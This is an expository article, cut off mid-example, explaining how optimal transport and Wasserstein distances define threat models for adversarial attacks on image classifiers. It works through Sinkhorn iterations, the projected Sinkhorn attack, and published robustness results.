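# Optimal transport and adversarial examples: Wasserstein-ball robustness, Sinkhorn-based attacks and certificates

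## What is optimal transport, and where does it meet adversarial examples?

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to rearrange one distribution of mass into another with the least work. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Defining "slightly" requires a measure of how far the altered input is from the original, and optimal transport can measure this distance as the least work needed to turn one into the other. Researchers have applied this measure both to the brightness within a single image and to the whole collection of images in a dataset. The mathematics is the same in both uses, but the attacks, defences and guarantees differ.

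### Attacks within a fixed limit

A neural-network classifier gives an image a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could alter the result. The set of changes an attacker is allowed to make is called the *threat model*. Most work uses a ball in one of the ℓp norms, meaning all changes whose norm is at most some limit ε. These norms treat an image as a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, which looks like faint noise.

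The standard way to search such a ball is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Starting from the original image, the attacker finds the small step v that raises the loss fastest, takes it, and then returns to the nearest point of the allowed set B if the step has left it:

x_new = proj_B(x + v), where v maximises v · ∇L(x) over all steps with ‖v‖ ≤ α.

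Both the step and the projection are trivial to compute in an ℓ∞ ball. The step changes every pixel by α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips any pixel that differs from its starting value by more than ε. The attacker repeats this a dozen to several hundred times.

In *adversarial training*, the trainer runs PGD on each training image against the current network, then updates the network's weights on the altered image instead of the original. The aim is to minimise the largest loss in the ball around each image, averaged over the data. PGD may not find that largest loss. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for any negative input. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper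 bound on *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the worst allowed change. A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change can alter a prediction, or push accuracy below or loss above a stated bound.

ℓp balls are a poor way to measure some changes to an image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) gives the example of an image with six pixels. Shifting its contents one pixel to the right changes every pixel by the maximum amount, so the ℓ∞ distance is as large as it can be, although the picture has barely moved. Turning all six pixels greyer keeps the ℓ∞ distance small, but in effect moves the brightness on the left across half the image. A measure based on transport ranks the shift as the smaller change. The choice of threat model still matters in practice, and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*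 (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness to diverse threat models as an open challenge even for certified defences.

### The transport problem

Gaspard Monge posed the original optimal transport problem in 1781. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes it in terms of a worker with a shovel who must turn one pile of sand into another of a prescribed shape with the least total effort. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 version allows the sand at one spot to be split among several destinations, and this is the version that computers solve.

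Take two lists of non-negative numbers, x and y, each summing to 1. The entry xᵢ is the mass now at location i, and yⱼ is the mass that should end up at location j. A *cost matrix* C holds the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from i to j. A *transport plan*, or coupling, is a table Π whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j. The problem is to

minimise ⟨Π, C⟩ = Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ
subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = yⱼ for every j, and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

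The row sums ensure that the plan accounts for all the mass in the old arrangement, and the column sums ensure that it produces the new one. Peyré and Cuturi describe the same problem in terms of logistics, with warehouse i holding xᵢ units, factory j needing yⱼ, and a haulier charging Cᵢⱼ to move each unit between them. At least one plan always exists, since Πᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ has the right sums. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a *linear program*, which reliable solvers can solve exactly. The difficulty is its size, since a plan between two 32-by-32 images, each with 1,024 pixels, has over a million entries.

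A row of three pixels illustrates what the linear program measures. Moving one unit of mass costs 1 between adjacent pixels and 2 between the first and third. The starting image is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

To reach (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the lowest-cost plan moves 0.1 from the second pixel to the third, at a cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. To reach (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), it moves 0.1 from the first pixel to the third, at a cost of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In both cases one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, so the ℓ∞ change is 0.1 and the ℓ1 change is 0.2. The ℓp norms don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The transport cost does, but only through C, so if every move had the same cost regardless of its length, the two transport costs would also be equal.

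The second target has more than one cheapest plan. The attacker can carry 0.1 straight from the first pixel to the third, or move 0.1 from the first to the second and another 0.1 from the second to the third. Both cost 0.2 here, but they part company once long moves carry an extra charge, which is how the members of the Wasserstein family differ. Let d(i, j) be the distance between locations i and j. For any p of 1 or more, the *Wasserstein distance* is

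Wₚ(x, y) = (the least value of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ d(i, j)ᵖ over all plans Π)^(1/p).

W₁ is the smallest average distance the mass can travel under any transport plan, and W₂ is the smallest root mean square distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) defines W∞ as the smallest radius r for which some plan moves no mass further than r. The amount of mass that travels that far does not affect W∞.

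| Change from (0.6, 0.4, 0) | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1 |

For W₂, moving the mass directly from the first pixel to the third has a transport cost of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, while the relay has a cost of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The relay is therefore optimal, and W₂ = √0.2, or about 0.45. The relay also explains the last column, because it moves no mass further than one pixel.

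Peyré gives a formula that shows how Wₚ depends on p. If all the mass starts at one point and a share t of it moves a distance of 1, then Wₚ = t^(1/p). For a share of 1%, W₁ is 0.01, W₂ is 0.1 and W∞ is 1. An attacker with a W₁ budget can therefore move a little mass a long way. The same move uses more of a W₂ budget, and a W∞ budget rules it out because it limits how far any of the mass can move. For any two distributions W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W∞, so at equal radius the W₁ ball is the largest of the three.

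### Prices that prove a plan is cheapest

A plan with cost 0.2 proves that the distance is at most 0.2. *Kantorovich duality* gives a way to prove that no plan is cheaper. Peyré and Cuturi explain it with a second story about the warehouses. The operator cannot solve the linear program and asks a vendor to take over. The vendor quotes a collection price fᵢ per unit at each warehouse and a delivery price gⱼ per unit at each factory. The operator can accept the quote if fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ Cᵢⱼ for every pair, because the vendor then never charges more than the haulier would. The total bill Σᵢ fᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼyⱼ for any acceptable quote is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The duality theorem adds that the highest acceptable bill equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

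For W₁, the two price lists collapse into one function f, and the condition on prices becomes a requirement that f differ between any two locations by no more than the distance between them. Such a function is called 1-Lipschitz. W₁(x, y) equals the largest gap between a 1-Lipschitz function's average under x and its average under y, which is the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein* formula. In the three-pixel case, take f = (2, 1, 0). Its average is 1.6 under (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 1.4 under (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The gap of 0.2 matches the cost of the plan, so no plan has a lower cost. Under (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the average is 1.5, and the gap of 0.1 again matches the plan's cost.

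The formula also limits how much a function's average can change, which makes it useful for certificates. If the function's slope never exceeds K, moving a distribution by a W₁ distance of ε changes the average by at most Kε. Peyré uses this to show that the worst average loss over a W₁ ball is at most the ordinary average loss plus the radius times the loss function's slope limit. The bound can be loose because the loss function may not be steep in the directions an attacker can use.

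### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iteration

Exact solvers are too slow for an attacker who must solve a transport problem at every PGD step. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, put the cost of exact methods at no less than the order of d³ log d for histograms with d entries, which made them prohibitive beyond a few hundred. Cuturi's remedy was to change the problem a little. The *entropy* of a plan, h(Π) = −Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, is large when the plan spreads mass over many routes and small when it concentrates mass on a few. *Entropic regularisation* rewards spread:

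minimise ⟨Π, C⟩ − (1/λ) h(Π), with the same row and column sums as before.

When λ is large the reward is faint and the solution approaches an exact optimal plan. When λ is close to zero the reward dominates, and the solution approaches the plan Πᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ, which ignores distance altogether. In between, the solution has a very convenient form. Setting the derivatives of the problem to zero shows that

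Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−λCᵢⱼ) · vⱼ

for some positive numbers uᵢ and vⱼ. The matrix in the middle is known from the start, so only one multiplier per row and one per column remain to be found. For two images of 1,024 pixels, a search over a million unknowns shrinks to one over 2,048.

The *Sinkhorn iteration* finds the multipliers by rescaling each row to have the right sum, which spoils the column sums. It then rescales each column, which disturbs the row sums a little, and repeats. For example, suppose there are two locations, with mass (0.75, 0.25) before and (0.5, 0.5) after. Let the cost of moving between them be 1, and let λ = log 4, so that exp(−λ) = 0.25. The starting matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. Both rows sum to 1.25, so the first row's multiplier is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 and the second's is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The columns then sum to 0.65 and 0.35, so their multipliers are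 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.769 and 0.5 / 0.35 ≈ 1.429, which completes one iteration.

| Stage | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0.25 | 0.25, 1 | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.6, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.462, 0.214 | 0.038, 0.286 | 0.676, 0.324 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| After a second iteration | 0.473, 0.260 | 0.027, 0.240 | 0.732, 0.268 | 0.5, 0.5 |
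| Limit | 0.476, 0.274 | 0.024, 0.226 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The exact plan moves 0.25 from the first location to the second and leaves the rest alone, at a cost of 0.25. The regularised plan moves 0.274 forward and 0.024 back, at a cost of about 0.299. The entropy term causes this unnecessary two-way movement, and a larger λ reduces it but requires more iterations. Once the sums match, the regularised plan is a valid transport plan, so its cost is never less than the true distance. If an attacker's regularised plan fits within a budget, the true distance does too.

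Each iteration needs only matrix–vector products, which graphics processors compute quickly and in bulk. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Cuturi found that the regularised distance stayed about 10% above the exact one even for large λ, but was several orders of magnitude faster to compute. Classifiers built on the regularised distance also made fewer errors than those built on the exact one, so Cuturi did not consider the gap a defect. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet later proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) that Cuturi's method approximates the true transport cost in time almost proportional to the size of the cost matrix.

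### Two kinds of mass

The linear program works for any kind of mass, and Wong and colleagues use pixel intensity. They scale an image so that its pixels sum to 1, set Cᵢⱼ to the straight-line distance between pixels i and j on the grid, and let the attacker use any image within W₁ distance ε of the original. This set is the *pixel-mass ball*. A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, or 5% of it by two. The limit applies to each image separately, so an attacker cannot change one image less in order to change another more. PGD also works here with a new projection step, for which Wong and colleagues devised a modified, "projected" Sinkhorn iteration.

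In the work of Sinha and colleagues, the mass is probability. Each of the n examples in a dataset is a point with mass 1/n in the space of possible inputs, and the adversary moves these points. The *distributional ball* is the set of all data distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the reference distribution. Sinha and colleagues usually measure each move by the squared distance between the old input and the new one, and they treat a label change as an infinite distance, so the adversary cannot mislabel the data. Their radius ρ therefore limits the average squared movement, which is equivalent to limiting the W₂ distance to √ρ. Training a model to minimise the worst expected loss over such a ball is called *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (WDRO).

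This second adversary has one budget shared across the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset holds 1,000 images and the limit is a W₁ distance of 0.1. The adversary may move every image by 0.1, 100 images by 1, or 20 images by 5. Sinha and colleagues note that, for the same cost function, an adversary with an average budget of ρ can do at least as much damage as one with a cap of ρ on each input. The distributional problem reduces to an ordinary attack on each input only with W∞, where every point has the same cap. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues make the same distinction between training goals: ordinary robust training averages the worst loss near each example and so covers local changes, while WDRO is meant to cover shifts of the data as a whole.

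| | Pixel-mass ball | Distributional ball |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Brightness, between pixels of one image | Probability, between possible inputs |
| What the radius means | Share of brightness × pixels travelled, separately for each image | Average movement of an example (or its mean square), shared across the dataset |
| What a certificate would promise | This image keeps its label however the attacker spends the budget | Expected loss, or the error rate, stays below a stated bound for every distribution in the ball |

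The two radii can't be converted into each other, because one measures distance in pixels on a grid and the other usually measures distance between whole images in an ℓp norm. Pixel transport could serve as the distance between images inside a distributional ball, but the two guarantees would still differ in kind. A bound on expected loss can hold even when a few examples fail completely, whereas a certificate for one image gives no information about any other.

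## What does a Wasserstein ball around an image contain?

Wong and colleagues measure the pixel-mass ball on normalised images, whose pixels sum to 1. For a greyscale image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, write ‖x‖₁ for the sum of those values, the image's total brightness. The ball of radius ε then contains every image x′ of the same size for which

W₁(x, x′) = the least ⟨Π, C⟩ over plans with row sums x/‖x‖₁ and column sums x′/‖x′‖₁,

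is at most ε, with C again holding the straight-line distances between pixels.

Mass cannot cross between the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, so an attacker can move red light around the picture but cannot turn it into blue. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divide each channel by its own total, then add the three per-channel distances to get the distance between two colour images.

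### Shifts, greying and single bright pixels

A simple example illustrates the contrast Wong and colleagues drew between shifting an image and greying it. Suppose a 28-by-28 image, the size of an MNIST digit, has a white left half and a black right half. Shifting the white block one pixel to the right moves all the mass by one pixel, so W₁ = 1. Greying the image by lowering white from 1 to 0.9 and raising black from 0 to 0.1 moves a tenth of the mass 14 pixels, so W₁ = 1.4. The order is reversed under the ℓ∞ distance, which is 1 for the shift and 0.1 for the greying.

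Shifting any image by one pixel gives a W₁ of 1, provided nothing bright falls off the edge, because the mass moves one pixel on average and no transport plan can produce the same result with a smaller average distance. That is a large radius by the standards of published attacks. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested radii from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.001 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, so none of their balls contains a one-pixel shift. A ball of radius 0.1 contains a blend of 90% of the original with 10% of a copy shifted by one pixel, which is how linear interpolation would render a shift of a tenth of a pixel.

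The ball also contains images that look much less natural. Suppose the pixel values of a digit sum to 100. A radius of 0.1 then lets the attacker move 10 units of brightness by one pixel, or 1 unit by ten pixels. Moving 1 unit can turn a black pixel fully white if it lies within ten pixels of the digit's white stroke. Because so many pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, certificates built from a separate interval for each pixel fail on this ball.

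Wong and colleagues noticed that their attack's changes followed the shapes in the original image. Wu and colleagues attribute this to heavy entropic regularisation. Their own attacks, which use little or no regularisation, tended to change only a few scattered pixels. When they increased the regularisation, the shapes reappeared, so the resemblance came from the algorithm rather than the Wasserstein ball.

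### Dimming and clamping

The original definition normalises images before comparing them, so the distance between an image and a copy at one-thirtieth of its brightness is zero. The dimmed copy therefore lies in every ball around the image, however small. Hu and colleagues divided the MNIST test images by 30 and gave them to the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks, which misclassified 86% of them. The attack used in that training never exploited this flaw because it multiplied each result by the original image's total brightness, so the training included no dimmed images.

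A second flaw is that a transport plan can move so much mass onto one pixel that its value exceeds 1, the maximum an image file can store. Attackers who work with ℓp balls *clamp* such a pixel, cutting its value back to 1. This keeps the image inside the ball, because the original pixel was within the valid range and clamping can only bring the altered one closer to it. Clamping can take an image outside a Wasserstein ball.

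A row of six pixels has values (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1), which sum to 2.5. An attacker limited to a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 moves the 0.5 one pixel to the left. The result is (1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), at a distance of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Clamping cuts the first pixel to 1 and the total to 2. After normalisation, the original is (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) and the clamped image is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). The optimal transport plan between them moves 0.1 of the mass one pixel left and another 0.1 four pixels right, so the distance is now 0.5, which is 2.5 times the limit.

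The flaw had little effect on the original results because the attack by Wong and colleagues often used less than half its budget, according to Hu and colleagues. When they built stronger attacks that used the full budget, clamping put the images over budget by 50% on average, and by more than 200% in some cases. Wu and colleagues raise the stricter objection that clamping destroys mass, and that the Wasserstein distance between images of unequal mass is undefined without normalisation.

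Hu and colleagues' corrected ball closes both holes:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W₁(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i }.

For colour images, the second condition must hold in each channel separately. If only the overall total had to match, an attacker could dim the red channel and brighten the blue without adding to the distance, because the distance normalises each channel on its own. The rule against movement between channels excludes this.

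The range condition can make the ball much smaller. The ball around an entirely white image contains only that image, since no pixel can take on more mass. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the strongest attack of Wu and colleagues left a standard network with 42.6% accuracy when they ignored the range condition and 63.4% when they enforced it. They attribute the gap to MNIST's many white pixels, which easily exceed the maximum value. Some of the gap may come from their method, which corrects the image once at the end instead of searching within the smaller ball throughout.

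Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* drops the requirement of equal mass. Its attack uses *unbalanced* transport, in which a plan's row and column sums may differ from the two images, subject to a penalty. Brightness can then change, so the set of allowed images is different.

### Local transport

A full transport plan for a 224×224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has billions of entries, more than most graphics processors can hold. Wong and colleagues therefore let each pixel send mass only to a small square around itself. With a 5×5 square, each row of the plan has at most 25 entries, and the plan for an MNIST digit shrinks from 614,656 entries to 19,600.

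Every image that a local plan can reach is in the full ball, so a successful attack remains valid. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be with a full plan, because the attack searches only part of the ball. In effect, the 5×5 square adds a W∞ limit to the W₁ budget, since no mass can travel more than two pixels horizontally or vertically. Hu and colleagues point out that this rules out translations of more than two pixels, however large ε is. It also rules out the white pixel ten pixels from the stroke, because the black pixels in between have no mass to move. In a photograph those pixels do have mass, so several short moves can together have the effect of a longer one.

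### Translation, rotation and blur

Wong and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein distance partly because it naturally covers standard manipulations such as scaling, rotation and translation. To test this idea, Hu and colleagues measured how far translation, rotation and Gaussian blur move an image, then compared a standard network with one adversarially trained on their own Wasserstein attack. In the table, translations are percentages of the image's width, blur widths are in pixels, and accuracies are percentages.

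| Change | MNIST: W₁ | Standard | Trained | CIFAR-10: W₁ | Standard | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
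| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, width 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, width 5 | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

W₁ measures natural change fairly well. When the image is translated four times as far, W₁ rises about fourfold on both datasets, while the ℓ2 distance only doubles (from 5.2 to 10.3 on MNIST and from 41.0 to 82.6 on CIFAR-10). The ℓ2 distance levels off because it depends on how much the old and new images overlap, and once a white stroke has moved clear of its old position, moving it further hardly changes the overlap.

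Training against the ball was much less useful. The trained network beat the standard one in only five of the eighteen altered cases. Three of those were the CIFAR-10 blurs, where at width 3 the trained network's accuracy was 69.5% and the standard network's was 35.1%. The other two were the 20° rotation on CIFAR-10, where it gained 6.5 points, and the longest translation on MNIST, where it gained one. The trained network did worse in the remaining thirteen cases, mostly because its accuracy on unaltered images was already lower, by 6 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. That gap does not explain every loss, since a 20° rotation on MNIST lowered the trained network's accuracy by 13.7 points and the standard network's by only 7.

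One of the two explanations Hu and colleagues offer is that adversarial training does not yet protect a network out to a large enough radius. Translating a digit by 5% moves it a W₁ distance of 1.0, and at about that radius their own attack cut the trained network's MNIST accuracy to 14%. If training could defend the whole ball at that radius, the network would also resist the translation. But the limited radius cannot fully explain the results. Blur of width 3 is the smallest change in the table, at 0.3 on MNIST, and the trained network was still more than 10 points less accurate than the standard one on those blurred digits. The standard network already classified 98.6% of them correctly, so training had almost no room to improve on it and still reduced ordinary accuracy.

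The other explanation is that the ball is too broad. A translation carries all the mass in one direction and a blur spreads it outwards evenly, whereas most of the ball consists of movements with no such pattern. A network trained on the worst of these learns little that is specific to translation. A trainer who knows that translations are likely can simply add translated images to the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest narrowing the ball to smooth movements, for example by limiting how much the direction and length of travel vary across the plan:

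Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖j − i‖² − ‖Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ (j − i)‖²,

where i and j stand for pixel positions. This quantity is zero for a pure translation and large for scattered moves. The constraint is not convex, however, so it does not fit easily into the existing projection methods, and they left the idea for future work.

### Comparing radii between papers

The same budget can be written as very different numbers. Here is ε = 0.1 for a 28-by-28 greyscale image whose pixel values sum to 100.

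| Form of the budget | Conversion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues: normalised radius | ε | 0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, in their tables: radius times number of pixels | 784 × ε | 78.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, inside their algorithm: unnormalised cost | ‖x‖₁ × ε | 10 |

Wu and colleagues report ε itself, so their radii for greyscale images are on the same scale as those of Wong and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' tables list ε times a multiplier. For MNIST the multiplier is 784, so an entry of 100 means an ε of about 0.13. For CIFAR-10 they do not state whether it is 1,024 (one per pixel) or 3,072 (one per pixel and channel), so an entry of 100 could mean 0.098 or 0.033. For colour images, Wu and colleagues also scale the budget by the total brightness of all three channels, while Hu and colleagues' formula adds up three separately normalised distances. If the channels are equally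 bright, the same change measures three times as large under Hu and colleagues' formula.

What the ball contains also depends on how diagonal moves are measured. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, count horizontal and vertical steps, so a move to a diagonal neighbour has length 2 instead of √2. The two distances differ by a factor of at most √2, so Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2 to make them valid for straight-line distance.

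They also give a one-way conversion to the ℓ1 norm. Moving mass m lowers some pixels by m in total and raises others by m, so it changes the normalised image by at most 2m in ℓ1. The transport cost is at least m because every move covers at least one pixel. A W₁ radius of ε therefore limits the ℓ1 change to at most 2ε. A small ℓ1 change does not guarantee a small W₁ distance, because the mass may have moved across the whole image. Unbalanced transport has no such conversion, and Subramanyam warns that the distances in that attack are not comparable with those of Wong and colleagues or Hu and colleagues.

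## How does a Sinkhorn-based attack work?

After each gradient step, PGD has to project the image back into the allowed set. In an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker can do this by clipping each pixel independently. The Wasserstein ball over pixel mass instead limits how far mass must move to turn the original image into the new one, so the pixels can't be handled separately. Wu (2020) notes in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* that even checking whether an image is in the ball means solving a large linear program.

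Wong and colleagues use the same gradient step as an ℓ∞ attacker, raising or lowering every pixel by the same amount according to the sign of the gradient. This usually changes the image's total brightness, and it brightens pixels far from any existing mass. The result is nearly always outside the Wasserstein ball, so after every step the attacker has to find the closest image inside it.

### The projection as a quadratic program

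Let x be the original image, scaled so that its pixels sum to 1, and let w be the image after the gradient step, on the same scale. The projection is the image z that solves

minimise ½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)²
subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every j, Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε, and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The projection fixes only the original image x. The solver chooses the transport plan and the destination image together, making the destination as close as possible to w while keeping the transport cost within a cap. In the ordinary transport problem, both images are fixed and the solver finds only the plan with the lowest transport cost. Each projection starts from x, not from the previous step's image, so the cap applies to the total change.

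The objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear, so this is a *quadratic program*. It has a single best z. Since z is the column sums of Π, the unknowns are the n² entries of the plan, or 614,656 for an MNIST digit. A general-purpose solver might solve one such problem, but an attack that takes 200 steps on each of the 10,000 MNIST test images has to solve two million.

The constraints also cancel part of the gradient step. Since z must sum to 1, adding the same amount to every pixel of w does not change the projection. For example, if the attacker brightens every pixel of the original equally, the projection returns the original.

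### From n² unknowns to 2n + 1

Wong and colleagues make the projection affordable with entropic regularisation, the device that Cuturi had used to compute distances. After multiplying through by λ, the problem becomes

minimise (λ/2) Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

under the same constraints. The second term is the negative of the plan's entropy. A larger λ gives more weight to staying close to w and less to spreading mass over many routes.

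The next move is to give each constraint a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier or *dual variable*. There is one αᵢ for each row sum, one βⱼ for each column sum, and a single ψ, which cannot be negative, for the transport budget. Adding the priced constraints to the objective gives

L = (λ/2) Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ + ψ(Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε) + Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ βⱼ(zⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ).

At the optimum, the derivative of L with respect to each unknown is zero. For an entry of the plan, this means 1 + log Πᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ − αᵢ − βⱼ = 0, and for a pixel of the new image it means λ(zⱼ − wⱼ) + βⱼ = 0. Rearranging gives

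Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ) and zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ.

The plan has the same form as in the basic Sinkhorn iteration, but the middle matrix depends on ψ instead of being fixed from the start, because the attacker doesn't know in advance how heavily distance must be penalized for the plan to fit the budget. The column sums, which are given in the basic iteration, are now the image the attacker is trying to find.

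Substituting these two expressions back into L removes Π and z altogether. What remains is the *dual problem*, which is to maximise

g(α, β, ψ) = −(1/2λ) Σⱼ βⱼ² − ψε + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼwⱼ − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ).

This function has 2n + 1 unknowns, or 1,569 for an MNIST digit. It is concave, and its maximum equals the minimum of the regularised projection problem, so solving one solves the other.

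### What each update does

*Projected Sinkhorn* climbs g by adjusting one group of variables at a time while holding the others still. It starts with every αᵢ and βⱼ at log(1/n) and ψ at 1, then repeats three updates:

1. αᵢ ← log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) exp(βⱼ)
2. βⱼ ← λwⱼ − W(λ exp(λwⱼ) sⱼ), where sⱼ = Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1)
3. ψ ← ψ + (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ², or 0 if that would be negative

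When the values settle, the algorithm returns z = w − β/λ.

The α update is the row step of the basic Sinkhorn iteration. It multiplies each row of the plan by the number that makes the row sum to xᵢ, so that the plan accounts for all the mass in the original image. Without the log xᵢ term, every row would sum to 1 regardless of the pixel's brightness.

The β update is where the method departs from ordinary Sinkhorn. Setting the derivative of g with respect to βⱼ to zero gives

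wⱼ − βⱼ/λ = exp(βⱼ) sⱼ.

The left side is zⱼ, the brightness of pixel j in the new image, and the right side is the total mass that the plan delivers there. The update chooses βⱼ to make them equal. Because βⱼ appears both inside and outside an exponential, solving for it requires the *Lambert W function*, defined by W(x) · exp(W(x)) = x. Writing t = λwⱼ − βⱼ turns the condition into t · exp(t) = λ exp(λwⱼ) sⱼ, so t = W(λ exp(λwⱼ) sⱼ), which gives the formula in step 2.

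The new pixel value is therefore W(λ exp(λwⱼ) sⱼ)/λ, a compromise between wⱼ and sⱼ. When λ is very large, it approaches wⱼ, the value that the gradient step produced. When λ is very small, the column multiplier stays close to 1 and the new value is close to sⱼ. For any positive sⱼ the result is positive, even if the gradient step pushed wⱼ below zero, so the projection never produces a negative pixel.

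The ψ update adjusts the penalty on moving mass. The factor exp(−ψCᵢⱼ) does not change the plan's entries for mass that stays put, but it shrinks all the others, and long moves shrink most. If the plan's transport cost exceeds ε, ψ must rise, and if the cost is below ε, ψ can fall. The right ψ has no closed formula because ψ appears in many exponentials with different values of Cᵢⱼ, so the algorithm takes one step of Newton's method, dividing the slope of g by its curvature. The slope is the transport cost minus ε, and the curvature, apart from its sign, is Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

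Each update partly undoes the others. Changing the columns disturbs the row sums, and changing the penalty on distance disturbs both the rows and the columns. As in the basic Sinkhorn iteration, these disturbances shrink with each round.

### A run on two pixels

Take an image of two pixels, x = (0.75, 0.25), with a cost of 1 for moving a unit of mass between them. Suppose the gradient step lowers the first pixel by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, giving w = (0.55, 0.45). The transport cost from x to w is 0.2, but the budget is ε = 0.1, so the exact projection of w is (0.65, 0.35), halfway between x and w.

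Let λ = 2. Wong and colleagues used λ = 1,000 on MNIST, but the formulas multiply λ by pixel masses, which are much smaller in a large image. The product of λ and the average pixel mass is 1 here and about 1.3 on MNIST.

The column multipliers start at 0.5 and ψ at 1. The middle matrix has exp(−1) = 0.368 on the diagonal and exp(−2) = 0.135 elsewhere, so before the α update each row sums to 0.5 × (0.368 + 0.135) = 0.252. The row multipliers are 0.75/0.252 = 2.98 and 0.25/0.252 = 0.99. The plan is now

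(0.548, 0.202)
(0.067, 0.183).

The rows sum to 0.75 and 0.25, as they should. But the plan moves 0.202 forward and 0.067 back, so its transport cost is 0.269, nearly three times the budget.

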